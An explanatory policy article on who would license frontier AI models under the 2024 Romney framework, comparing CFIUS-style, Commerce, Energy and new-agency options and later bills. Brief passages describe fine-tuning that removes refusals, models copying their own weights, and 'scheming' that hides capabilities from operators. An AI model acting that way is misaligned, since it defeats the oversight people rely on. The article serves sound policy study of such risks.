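# Who would oversee frontier AI: the four agency options in Mitt Romney's 2024 framework

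## What the framework proposed and the choice it left to Congress

The Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks is a two-page proposal for federal oversight of the most powerful artificial intelligence models in the United States. Four senators published it on 16 April 2024: the Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, the Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and the independent Angus King of Maine. The framework would require a company that had built such a model to get a federal licence before releasing it. The senators left Congress to choose who would issue the licence from four options: a new committee drawn from several agencies, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, or a new agency.

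Congress has not chosen an agency. In December 2024 the same senators, joined by Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, chose Commerce in a bill that would have set up a review office there (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The bill never became law. Three newer proposals were under consideration in early December 2026. Each would place a new regulator in Commerce and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

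### Why the senators wrote it

The framework was attached to a letter to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, the four senators then leading the Senate's work on AI legislation. Romney had told a Senate hearing the previous September that he was "more terrified about AI" than convinced it would improve the world, according to the Utah news outlet KSL in *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*.

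In the letter, which the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) published with the framework, the senators acknowledge the more familiar worries about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, but argue that a comprehensive law should also guard against catastrophic misuse. Much of their evidence comes from testimony. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had told the Senate energy committee that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. At another hearing that month, senators heard that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to such risks from general-purpose models. The senators concede that a dedicated person can already find much of the dangerous information online, but they argue that the risk becomes clearer once a single tool combines that knowledge and makes it available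 to non-experts through simple prompts.

Part of an oversight system already existed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required Commerce to collect reports from companies training the largest models. Companies had to describe their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in eleven to twelve days.

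The order split the technical work between two of the departments that later appeared on the senators' list, but it gave no one the power to stop a model's release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards body within Commerce, had to write guidelines for red-team tests and start work on ways to evaluate cyber and biological capabilities. Energy had to develop tools for testing whether a model's outputs could amount to nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among others.

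Presidents can also revoke executive orders. The senators asked Congress to consider a permanent framework, and nine months later, on 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the existing order, according to the White House notice *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Executive Order 14409 partly replaced it in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that developers are asked to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the tests concern cyber capabilities. The order does not make clear which organisations should do some of the technical work or what resources they would have.

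### Which models and which risks

The framework applies to "frontier models", which the senators define by two conditions. The developer must have used more than 10^26 operations in training, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and the model must either be broadly capable and general-purpose or be intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators meant this definition to cover only future models, not those already on the market in April 2024.

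The framework omits the executive order's lower computing threshold for models trained on biological data. A model trained on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations would have fallen under the order's reporting rule but falls outside the framework, even if it could help someone design a pathogen.

Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University's Center for Global Affairs, told the business news site PYMNTS that the plan's key challenge would be defining which types and uses of AI it covers (*Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*). The threshold resolves much of this, since a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. "Broadly-capable" can't be measured in the same way, though few models trained on that scale would plausibly fall outside it.

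The framework's four "extreme risks" are that a model helps someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. All four involve a person misusing the model. Biden's order had also called for test results on whether a model could replicate or spread itself, but the framework has no equivalent.

### What the overseer would have to do

The senators call the body in charge the "oversight entity". Its work would start with hardware: companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI development would report large purchases or heavy use, and would have to know and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. The entity would need little scientific skill to receive these reports, but it would have to keep them confidential, because they would reveal who is preparing to train a large model. It would also need a way to catch suppliers that don't report.

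Developers would then notify the overseer, before starting a training run, that they were building a frontier model. The agency would have no model to test yet, but it would know how much computing the developer planned to use and perhaps what the model was for. The framework gives it no express power to forbid the run.

During development, companies would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent anyone from stealing the model or leaking it early. The senators write only that developers "could be required" to report on these steps, and they don't specify who would write the standards. An agency that received the reports would need staff who could judge whether the safeguards were real, however well the reports described them. It would also need to keep the reports secure, because an intruder could use them to find each company's weaknesses.

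The heaviest duty would be to undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence before releasing a model. The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so an overseer could not refuse a licence because a model was biased or likely to eliminate jobs. Licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model might be licensed for open-source release, which lets anyone download and modify it, while a riskier model might be licensed only for vetted customers or limited public use.

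An agency cannot do this on documents alone. In comments to Romney's office, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, explained that current misuse tests rely on experts to identify the most dangerous actions. Testers then check whether the model, alone or with a non-expert user, can carry them out. Researchers still lacked a sound way to tell whether a test had drawn out everything a model could do. Testing is harder for the open-source tier because developers often make a model refuse dangerous requests through fine-tuning, a round of additional training, and further fine-tuning can undo this quickly and cheaply. MIRI advised treating any model with public weights as though it had no such protection, so an overseer would have to judge the open-source version by what it could do without its refusals.

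This kind of testing also involves secrets. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, examiners need to know which answers are correct, and some of that knowledge is classified. Developers would also be handing over unreleased products. An agency that finds a model unsafe needs the legal power to reject it, which in practice requires an act of Congress. Reese said of the plan generally that new oversight powers would require new law.

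The last duty is to study unforeseen challenges and new risks and report on them to Congress, so that the rules keep up with the technology. This is research more than enforcement, and an office busy with licence applications could easily neglect it.

### Four candidates and no recommendation

The framework gives the options in this order:

- A new interagency body, possibly modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for national security risks.
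- The Department of Commerce, working through NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.
- The Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories.
- A new agency with these responsibilities.

The framework describes each option in one to three sentences, without listing drawbacks or ranking the options. The entry for a new agency comes closest to an argument against the others, with its statement that frontier models pose new risks that do not fit neatly within existing agencies' jurisdictions. Some readers still saw a preference. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *US Senate Gets Ready to Pile More AI Responsibilities on NIST* (2024) that the framework and a separate Senate bill would expand NIST's role and create no dedicated regulator, although the senators' fourth option is a new agency.

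Under the framework, whichever body Congress picks should have experts in biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and nuclear security, as well as skilled AI scientists and engineers. The security experts could be detailees, meaning federal employees whom one agency lends to another for a fixed time. The framework suggests no source for the AI staff. This difference matters because the government has long employed weapons specialists it can lend, while frontier AI engineers mostly work for the companies the overseer would license.

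The senators presented the framework as a draft. They described the letter as an attempt to start a dialogue and asked experts, industry and others for feedback. Senator Jack Reed's office set a deadline of 17 May in its press release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

### What outside readers made of it

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers the closest comparison of the framework with other plans. It covers four other proposals: OpenAI's own risk policy, a plan from three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, and the California bill SB-1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024. It describes the framework as "much shorter and less specific" than the others. The framework states no consequences for a developer or hardware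 supplier that breaks the rules. This gap affects every agency option equally, because even a well-staffed agency would have little power over a company that faced no penalty for releasing a model without a licence.

According to CSET's study, four of the five proposals it compares depend on the government having enough talent for technical tasks such as setting standards. Where the government lacks that talent, most of the plans would need extra provisions to train, attract and keep people. The study does not recommend an agency or judge any of the plans on its merits. Because it includes a state bill and covers government in general, it also cannot show whether, for example, Energy is better placed than Commerce. It does suggest that moving the work to a different department would not by itself provide the technical staff needed.

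When comparing the scholars' paper with the California bill, Narayanan and colleagues also contrast licensing with reports on computing power. The senators' framework combines both. Licensing requires lawmakers to designate an overseer and developers to comply with it. Requiring reports from those who buy and sell computing power would be easier. A licensing scheme also has to protect national security without shutting out less established firms, and the senators themselves wrote that new requirements must not bar new entrants.

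MIRI, which sent its comments on the day of the deadline, named no preferred agency either. It wanted whichever agency became the regulator to be able to change the computing threshold quickly. The senators had said that the threshold would be reviewed regularly, but not who could change it. MIRI's reason was that better training methods, by its estimate, halve the computing needed to reach a given level of capability about every eight months. At that rate, a model matching one that took 10^26 operations in April 2024 would need 10^26 × 2^(−t/8) operations t months later. By December 2026, after 32 months, it would need about 6 × 10^24, far below the threshold. Congress would have to vote on each change to a threshold written into statute, so MIRI was in effect asking it to delegate real rule-making power.

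MIRI also asked for mandatory external audits of safety and security, by the overseer or another suitable organisation. Outside auditors could help an agency that is short of engineers, but suitable ones may be hard to find. CSET points to research showing that some auditors lack independence and that audit standards are often poorly scoped.

MIRI's main request was for evaluations of risks from "model autonomy", in which a system causes harm that no user intended, for instance by copying its own weights to a less secure location. Such harm could occur during training or internal use, so MIRI wanted testing during development as well as before release. This would expand the overseer's job, which would then require access to companies' unfinished models and expertise outside the four fields from which the senators proposed to borrow staff.

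IBM opposed licensing altogether. Chris Padilla, its vice president for government and regulatory affairs, argued that the law should instead hold developers and users liable in court for the harm they cause, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Padilla was discussing licensing in general, not this framework, but his view implies that none of the four candidates is needed. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, also writing about frontier AI generally, took the opposite position, that rules that wait for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. Scharre's argument is stronger for the weapons on the senators' list, because a lawsuit after a biological attack can at best compensate survivors.

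Schumer's group, to which the letter was addressed, did not take up the question. It issued its policy road map in May 2024. According to Roll Call, the road map and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk only once and sent AI legislation to the ordinary committees. When asked in June whether his proposal would pass that year, Romney said he thought it was unlikely.

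## Creating a new body: an interagency committee or a separate agency

Under two of the framework's four options, Congress would create a new body, either an interagency committee of existing departments or a separate agency.

The senators include a committee among their options because the government's experts on pathogens, nerve agents, nuclear weapons and hacking work in different departments. A committee could draw on all of them and keep the departments coordinated. The senators name CFIUS as a possible model but give almost no other detail about how the committee would operate, so the option depends heavily on whether a system for vetting foreign investments would also work for AI models.

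### How CFIUS reviews a deal

CFIUS has nine voting members and is chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The other eight are the secretaries of Commerce, Energy, Defense, State and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the head of the White House science office and the U.S. Trade Representative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor take part without a vote. An AI committee built the same way would therefore probably include Commerce and Energy, the two existing departments on the senators' list.

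A review normally begins when the companies involved in a deal notify the committee. Most do so voluntarily, since the law requires a filing only in certain cases, such as when a foreign government is buying a substantial interest in a sensitive business. Companies have reason to file anyway, because clearance largely protects a deal from later action, while the committee can review an unreported deal at any time. They can submit a short declaration, which the committee assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review.

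Treasury runs the review with at least one other department that knows the field. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat, and the committee considers that analysis alongside the vulnerabilities the deal would expose and the possible consequences for national security. If concerns remain, the committee can investigate for up to 45 more days, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. Companies have three business days to answer its questions unless staff grant them longer, according to the CFIUS website.

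The committee can clear a deal subject to conditions. It might limit who has access to a technology, require a company to keep certain facilities in the United States, or make it appoint a government-approved security officer. If no conditions would resolve the problem, the committee can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. The president can block a deal only after finding credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security and that no other law deals with the risk adequately. Including all extensions, the process takes up to 120 days.

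Presidents have blocked 11 deals since 1990, and two of those orders never took effect. Most of the difficult cases end before the president decides. In 2025 the committee received 207 full notices and investigated 114 of them, the Congressional Research Service reports. The committee attached conditions in 25 cases, and companies abandoned seven deals after refusing its terms or after it could not resolve its concerns.

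### Could a committee license AI models?

Such a committee would be well suited to some of the framework's duties. It could receive the reports on computing power and planned training runs, since CFIUS already has strict confidentiality rules for this kind of commercial information. The law prohibits CFIUS from publishing what companies file, with few exceptions, and CFIUS does not confirm that a filing exists. Checking the foreign customers of computing suppliers would also resemble CFIUS's current work.

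The framework's tiered licences are similar to the conditions CFIUS places on transactions. A committee could allow a developer to offer a risky model only to vetted customers, then assign a department to check that the developer complied. It could also require the developer to monitor users' requests and the model's answers. MIRI considers such monitoring a more effective safeguard than training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

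But Congress would have to change two features of the CFIUS system. First, most foreign investors can complete a deal without asking the committee, but the framework would require developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. Second, CFIUS must ask the president to block a deal, while the framework's overseer would decide on licences itself. If Congress kept the president's role, only the president could refuse a licence outright.

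Evaluating the models is a harder problem. CFIUS can learn much of what it needs from company documents and intelligence reports, but an AI overseer has to run experiments on the models. The testing methods that MIRI found inadequate also need more research, and officials who meet to decide individual cases can't do that research between meetings. Setting cybersecurity standards and studying new risks for Congress would also require a permanent technical staff.

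A committee could rely on one of its members for this staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the five member departments that monitor most CFIUS conditions. Its *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) reports that all five had dedicated monitoring staff. Officials also said they often took specialists on company visits, including Navy engineers, Army chemists and Energy Department physicists. An AI committee could similarly leave testing to a permanent team in one department and vote on the licence once it had the results.

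But the committee would then depend on that department to hire enough people, and CFIUS has had trouble with this. Officials at three of the five departments told GAO they lacked the resources to meet demand for monitoring or expand it. Defense wanted each officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but officers had about 27. Treasury thought it should generally visit companies at least once a year but was visiting many about once every three years. Energy sometimes declined to lead on cases in its own field because it lacked the resources. Treasury chairs CFIUS, but its officials said they could not direct other agencies to change their staffing.

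Those findings concern what happens after CFIUS approves a deal, so they don't show that its initial reviews are poor. An AI committee would also have far fewer companies to watch. CFIUS had almost 230 sets of conditions in force at the end of 2022, while only a handful of developers train models at the scale the framework covers. Still, the chair of an AI committee could likewise be responsible for a safety decision without controlling the people who do the tests. The senators kept a CFIUS-like review in their December 2024 bill but gave it to an office within Commerce.

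### The case for a separate agency

The framework's argument for a new agency is that the risks are novel and fit no existing jurisdiction. This is more convincing when applied to the models than to the risks. Several departments already work on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, but a single general-purpose model could contribute to all four. Making one agency responsible for the whole model would avoid splitting its oversight by type of threat.

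A new agency would still have to work with existing ones. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, points out that Congress would need to define the new agency's jurisdiction, and that existing agencies might have to transfer projects to it or find ways to collaborate. The senators' staffing plan would require some collaboration, since they suggest borrowing weapons specialists from other departments.

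In May 2023, 11 months before the framework, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with technology and national security, compared several ways to organise an AI regulator in a draft memo, *Options for an AI Governance Entity*. According to the memo, a standalone agency would concentrate expertise and institutional memory in one place, respond more flexibly to new technology and keep problems from falling between departments. But it could be slow and expensive to establish, might struggle to attract and keep qualified staff, and could draw regulation away from departments that know particular industries well.

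An office inside an existing department could use that department's legal powers and resources, and would probably cost less. But the department's older mission might narrow the office's view of AI, and the office might struggle with cases that involved another agency's responsibilities. SCSP also considered a White House unit, which could coordinate neutrally but not regulate directly. SCSP's memo does not consider a committee like CFIUS. It also assumes that government would regulate important uses of AI sector by sector, so its concern about losing industry knowledge applies less to a licence that covers only four weapons risks.

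SCSP's staffing options are more relevant to the framework, because the senators did not explain where the overseer would find AI engineers. A permanent staff would build expertise inside government and reduce conflicts of interest, but would be expensive. Rotating fellows from companies and universities would cost less and bring current knowledge. But companies might hesitate to submit their models for fear that a reviewer would learn their secrets and later work for a competitor. Part-time contractors would raise similar conflicts and might not supply enough people. A federally funded research centre could provide more lasting expertise, although SCSP was unsure whether it would reduce total costs or attract good people for the long term.

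### Reese's objections

Nicholas Reese, the New York University professor who questioned the framework's scope, also opposed a new agency, calling it "an extreme step" in comments to PYMNTS in April 2024. He argued that it would add another layer of approval before the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies could use AI, at a time when they needed to be more agile.

The text that the Office of Senator Reed published gives this worry little support. Only the developer would need a licence, and only before releasing a frontier model, so an intelligence agency that bought a licensed model would not have to apply for anything. But the senators include no exemption for national security work, and they don't explain whether a company "releases" a model when it delivers it only to the Pentagon. A government laboratory that trained its own frontier model might also count as a developer.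 Congress could settle these questions with an exemption or a separate classified procedure. The same delay could arise if Commerce or Energy issued the licences, so this is an objection to licensing more than to a new agency.

Reese preferred the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which he considered "ideally positioned" to oversee the overlap between AI and such weapons. Homeland Security is not on the senators' list. The office's work matches the chemical, biological and nuclear parts of the framework but fits the cyber part less well. Congress would still have to give the office licensing powers and the money to hire AI engineers. The case for it is strongest if an overseer mainly needs to understand weapons. If the work is mostly testing models, the office would need much the same technical staff as a new agency.

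### Two plans for an independent regulator

The Center for AI Policy complained that the framework created no dedicated regulator. It had published a plan for one a week earlier, on 9 April 2024. Its model law would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with emergency powers over AI. The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in its *Release* (2024) that private companies lack the right incentives to fully address the risk.

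According to *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi's section-by-section reading of the bill, the president would appoint the agency's head with the Senate's consent. Developers of "high-concern" systems would need separate permits for their hardware, training, holding the model's weights and deployment. A randomly chosen panel of three officials would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. Systems trained with at least 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the framework's threshold, would need monthly tests.

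The bill would also let the agency hire faster than usual and pay many employees 150% of the normal base salary. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years. That would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who best understand how developers build and test these models. thezvi worried about people moving between regulator and industry but thought the rule might be too harsh.

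The agency's discretion was a further concern. Officials would score each application partly on the company's reputation, which could help them stop a careless developer but could also let them favour insiders or punish companies the administration disliked. One person with knowledge of legislation told the blogger thezvi that an existing agency would handle the management, expertise and enforcement better. Thezvi thought a new agency might move faster, attract better people and develop its own culture, but left the question open.

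A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) revised the plan to exempt developers that spent less than $1 billion on training and to give much of the testing to independent auditors. A Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit. The government would then have to hire fewer engineers, though still enough to recognise a bad audit.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a 2025 brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposed taking the AI Safety Institute out of the Commerce Department and making it an independent regulator. The institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, is part of NIST and tests models by agreement with their developers. Under the proposal, a commission with staggered terms and a near-even balance between the parties would run it, much as commissioners run the Securities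 and Exchange Commission, and fees from AI companies could pay for it.

This regulator would have a much larger job than the framework's overseer. It would license training runs above 10^25 operations, as well as large data centres and applications, and it would prohibit AI that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks. The argument for independence is stronger if an agency has to forbid a whole line of research that powerful companies want to pursue. Congress may not need a separate commission for a review limited to four weapons risks.

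ControlAI is flexible about where the institute should sit. In a footnote, it acknowledges that moving the institute would have many drawbacks as well as benefits. Congress could instead leave it in Commerce, put it in Energy or Homeland Security, or create a coordinating body like CFIUS. The group rules out only the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal restrictions such as the rules on "US persons" would make it hard for them to work with American AI companies.

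### Both ideas in 2026

In May 2026, the White House was considering an executive order that could assign several agencies to test new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), which cited a New York Times report. This was similar to the committee idea. The White House's cyber office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local government. The Pentagon plan would have added the kind of check on government users that Reese feared, without creating a new agency.

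A working group of officials and technology executives would have designed the wider review. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported the next day that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them.

President Trump chose the voluntary approach on 2 June, when he signed Executive Order 14409. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The order cites "national security considerations that require coordinated action across executive departments and agencies" (quoted in Daily, Halse and colleagues, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). This is close to the senators' reason for an interagency body. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, runs the classified benchmarks, according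 to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design a procedure for developers to consult the government before a release (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

But the order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing or preclearance requirement, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Developers can decline the order's review, whereas the framework would have let the overseer reject a developer.

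Ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both models down for everyone, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 30 June. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser of SCSP, writing in a personal capacity, used the episode to argue for a permanent AI security review agency.

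Rasser mainly argues that the government had no trusted way to check the claim and few remedies short of a shutdown. The proposed agency would review models for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to examine the specific claim, using results from the first review. It could then require a patch, restrict access or issue a temporary order, depending on the danger. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. The government would have to prove its case, whereas the framework would put that burden on the developer.

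Rasser would build the agency around CAISI and bring in staff on loan from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories. This would give a separate agency the borrowed expertise that attracted the senators to a committee. Funding is an obstacle. CAISI had roughly 30 staff and had received about $30 million in total since 2024, while Rasser points to proposals for $100 million a year.

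Critics fear that the AI industry would capture such an agency or that politicians would control it. Rasser replies that the existing system is worse, because a competitor's private report led to a shutdown with no independent check and no public explanation. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders and published findings would make interference harder, but a cabinet secretary could still use export controls to bypass the agency unless Congress limited those powers as well.

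None of the three main proposals before Congress in December 2026 would create an interagency committee or a separate agency. A June draft from the House Science Committee Republicans (2026) comes a little closer to a separate agency. It would allow the Commerce Secretary to study whether CAISI should become its own agency within the department.

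## The Department of Energy

The Department of Energy already employs many of the weapons specialists that a committee or a new agency would have to borrow. The framework, as published by Senator Jack Reed's office, also cites the department's expertise in high-performance computing, its oversight of the national laboratories, and its long experience with restricted data, classified information and national security. "Restricted data" is a legal category that mainly covers nuclear weapon design and the production of material for those weapons.

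### What the laboratories could contribute

The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Their research now ranges from batteries and fusion to biology and nuclear weapons. According to a Senate bill from July 2024, which Congress never passed, the laboratories had more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons, partly by using large computer simulations.

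In September 2023, David Turk, then the department's deputy secretary, told the Senate energy committee that NNSA laboratories were studying how AI could improve an adversary's understanding of nuclear devices (*Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, 2023). He said they were also working with companies to analyse models' outputs and develop safeguards, and using their knowledge of weapons to work out how AI could shorten the time a country needs to build a weapon.

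Turk also told the committee that Energy ran four of the world's ten fastest openly benchmarked supercomputers. These machines would be more useful for testing frontier models than for building them. The fastest, Frontier, performs about 10^18 calculations per second, so it would need roughly three years to perform 10^26, though AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which such machines do faster. Running a finished model takes far less computing power. The machines' operators could also judge whether a company's reports about its computing use were plausible.

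The department's access to classified information matters most when testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. If the model were asked to solve a weapon design problem, an examiner without a security clearance might be unable to tell a working answer from a plausible mistake. An examiner with a clearance could recognize the difference but couldn't enter classified information into a model running on the developer's ordinary servers. The test results would also need protection, since a list of the model's correct answers could help someone build the weapon.

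At the same hearing, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, whose warning about small groups working in secret appears in the senators' letter, proposed a way to handle this. Stevens (2023) argued in *Testimony of Rick Stevens* that researchers needed to use and evaluate the most powerful models inside "secure enclaves", which are closed computing environments. For a company's model, that would generally mean giving the department a copy, including the weights.

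Secrecy is less of an obstacle in biology, where much of the relevant science is public. Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the hearing, described an exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training questioned ordinary chatbots. Within an hour, the chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens. Anna Puglisi of CSET cautioned that many steps lie between a genetic sequence and large-scale harm, according to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*. Examiners therefore need to know which steps attackers usually fail at and whether a model helps with those.

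Classified intelligence about what attackers are attempting could help here, and Turk noted that Energy has its own intelligence branch. But he also said that other agencies already had biodefence programmes and that the laboratories worked for them too. An Energy overseer would probably need those agencies' help with biological tests, but it could do most of the nuclear work itself.

The laboratories might also ease the shortage of AI engineers. Turk acknowledged that private companies could pay far more than the government, but said the laboratories had more flexibility because not all their staff were civil servants. Argonne, for example, has a partnership with the University of Chicago. Powerful computers and unusual data also attract researchers, but there might still not be enough who would choose to test other people's models rather than build their own.

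### Stevens's case for Energy

The senators quoted Stevens on the danger, but Stevens did not ask Congress to make Energy a regulator. The testimony describes the department as a "trusted neutral party" that could develop methods for assessing other organisations' models and share those methods with the regulators, without taking on licensing itself.

Stevens's main technical argument was that people could not evaluate every large language model by hand, because more than 1,000 were in circulation in the United States and more than 100 in China. Stevens wanted to use supercomputers and other AI systems to automate as much of the work as possible. The framework's computing threshold makes automation less urgent, because it would cover only a handful of frontier models, which an agency could examine individually. Automation would still help with each one, since examiners can't manually try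 every way of asking a general-purpose model for dangerous information.

Even with better tests, the department could measure a dangerous capability that neither it nor the developer knew how to remove. Stevens told the senators that companies, laboratories and universities all lacked a reliable way to align models with human values.

When Senator Maria Cantwell asked how Energy and NIST could work together, Stevens said they were already discussing how to connect Energy's resources to NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Commerce would supply much of the method, and Energy would supply computers and scientists. Congress could therefore use the laboratories without making Energy the licensing agency. The four senators took this approach in their December 2024 bill, which gave Energy a supporting role.

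The claim that Energy is neutral is harder to accept if the department both develops AI and licenses it. In the same testimony, Stevens called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build advanced AI for science, energy and national security, and expected the laboratories to become "a primary developer" of models for scientific and security uses. *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research* (Taylor, 2023) reported that Manchin likewise wanted to expand Energy's AI research and avoid duplicate programmes at other agencies. Neither argued that the department should regulate private developers.

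Energy's ties to those developers have since grown. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act formalised a push for the laboratories to collaborate with frontier AI companies, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Energy is also combining its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools in a programme called the Genesis Mission. These partnerships could help its examiners understand new models better, but they could also make it awkward for the department to refuse a licence to a company whose help it needed.

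### Research and testing without licences

In September 2024, Representatives Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, proposed the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have expanded the department's AI work without giving it power over private companies. It would have authorised $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030 for research, computing facilities and training.

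Some of this research would have helped an overseer. The department would have funded work on making AI systems secure, controllable and easier to verify. It would have worked with Commerce and Homeland Security to study ways to counter hostile uses of AI in biological, chemical and nuclear threats. It would also have set up classified and unclassified data platforms for research on AI risks.

But the bill mostly concerned the department's own needs. Its list of safety and security risks would have covered AI systems relevant to the department's missions, and its risk policies would have had to follow NIST's framework. It specifically required only one testbed, for energy-efficient hardware and algorithms. Companies could have joined research projects, but the bill would not have required them to submit a model or wait for approval before releasing one.

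The Senate's much larger version would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years and required evaluations of AI risks, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. AGORA lists both the House and Senate bills as defunct.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, went further in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas the framework also sets a condition on what the model is for.

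A developer would have to give the department, on request, whatever it needed to run the programme, which could include the model's code, weights and training data, and details of its design and training. The department could then run the model in a classified environment instead of relying on access through the company's website. It would also hold copies of some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and the bill contains no specific rules for protecting them.

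The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would try to get around a model's safeguards using methods at least as strong as those they expected to see in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. It would send each participant a report on the risks found and recommend ways to contain or reduce them.

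The Department of Energy would look for many risks besides help with weapons. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", such as an AI system hiding its capabilities from its operators. These provisions cover much of the autonomous behaviour that MIRI wanted to add to the framework. The list also includes significant harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. Weapons laboratories have no obvious advantage in judging those effects, which may depend more on how people use a model than on what it does in a test.

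A developer that refused to participate or withheld material could not release its system, even to selected customers. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Because the duty to participate begins when a developer takes steps to start training, Energy could also request information about a model that a company was building or using only internally.

The bill does not make release depend on the test results. If examiners found that a model gave useful instructions for a nuclear weapon, they would report the danger and recommend safeguards, but a developer that had cooperated fully could still release the model. The framework's overseer could refuse a licence in the same situation. Hawley and Blumenthal do not specify whether a company must wait for the tests to finish, and they give Energy no deadline, so officials might be able to delay a release by treating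 the company's participation as incomplete.

The senators also postpone the choice of a permanent regulator. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Energy would have to recommend a system of federal oversight to Congress, including any licensing rules and any new office or agency needed to run it. The department would therefore advise on whether to keep its own oversight role. It would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

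The bill authorises no money for the tests. The Energy Secretary could propose a new computing threshold, but Congress would have to approve it through a joint resolution, which is slower than the quick changes MIRI had asked for.

### The dispute over nationalisation

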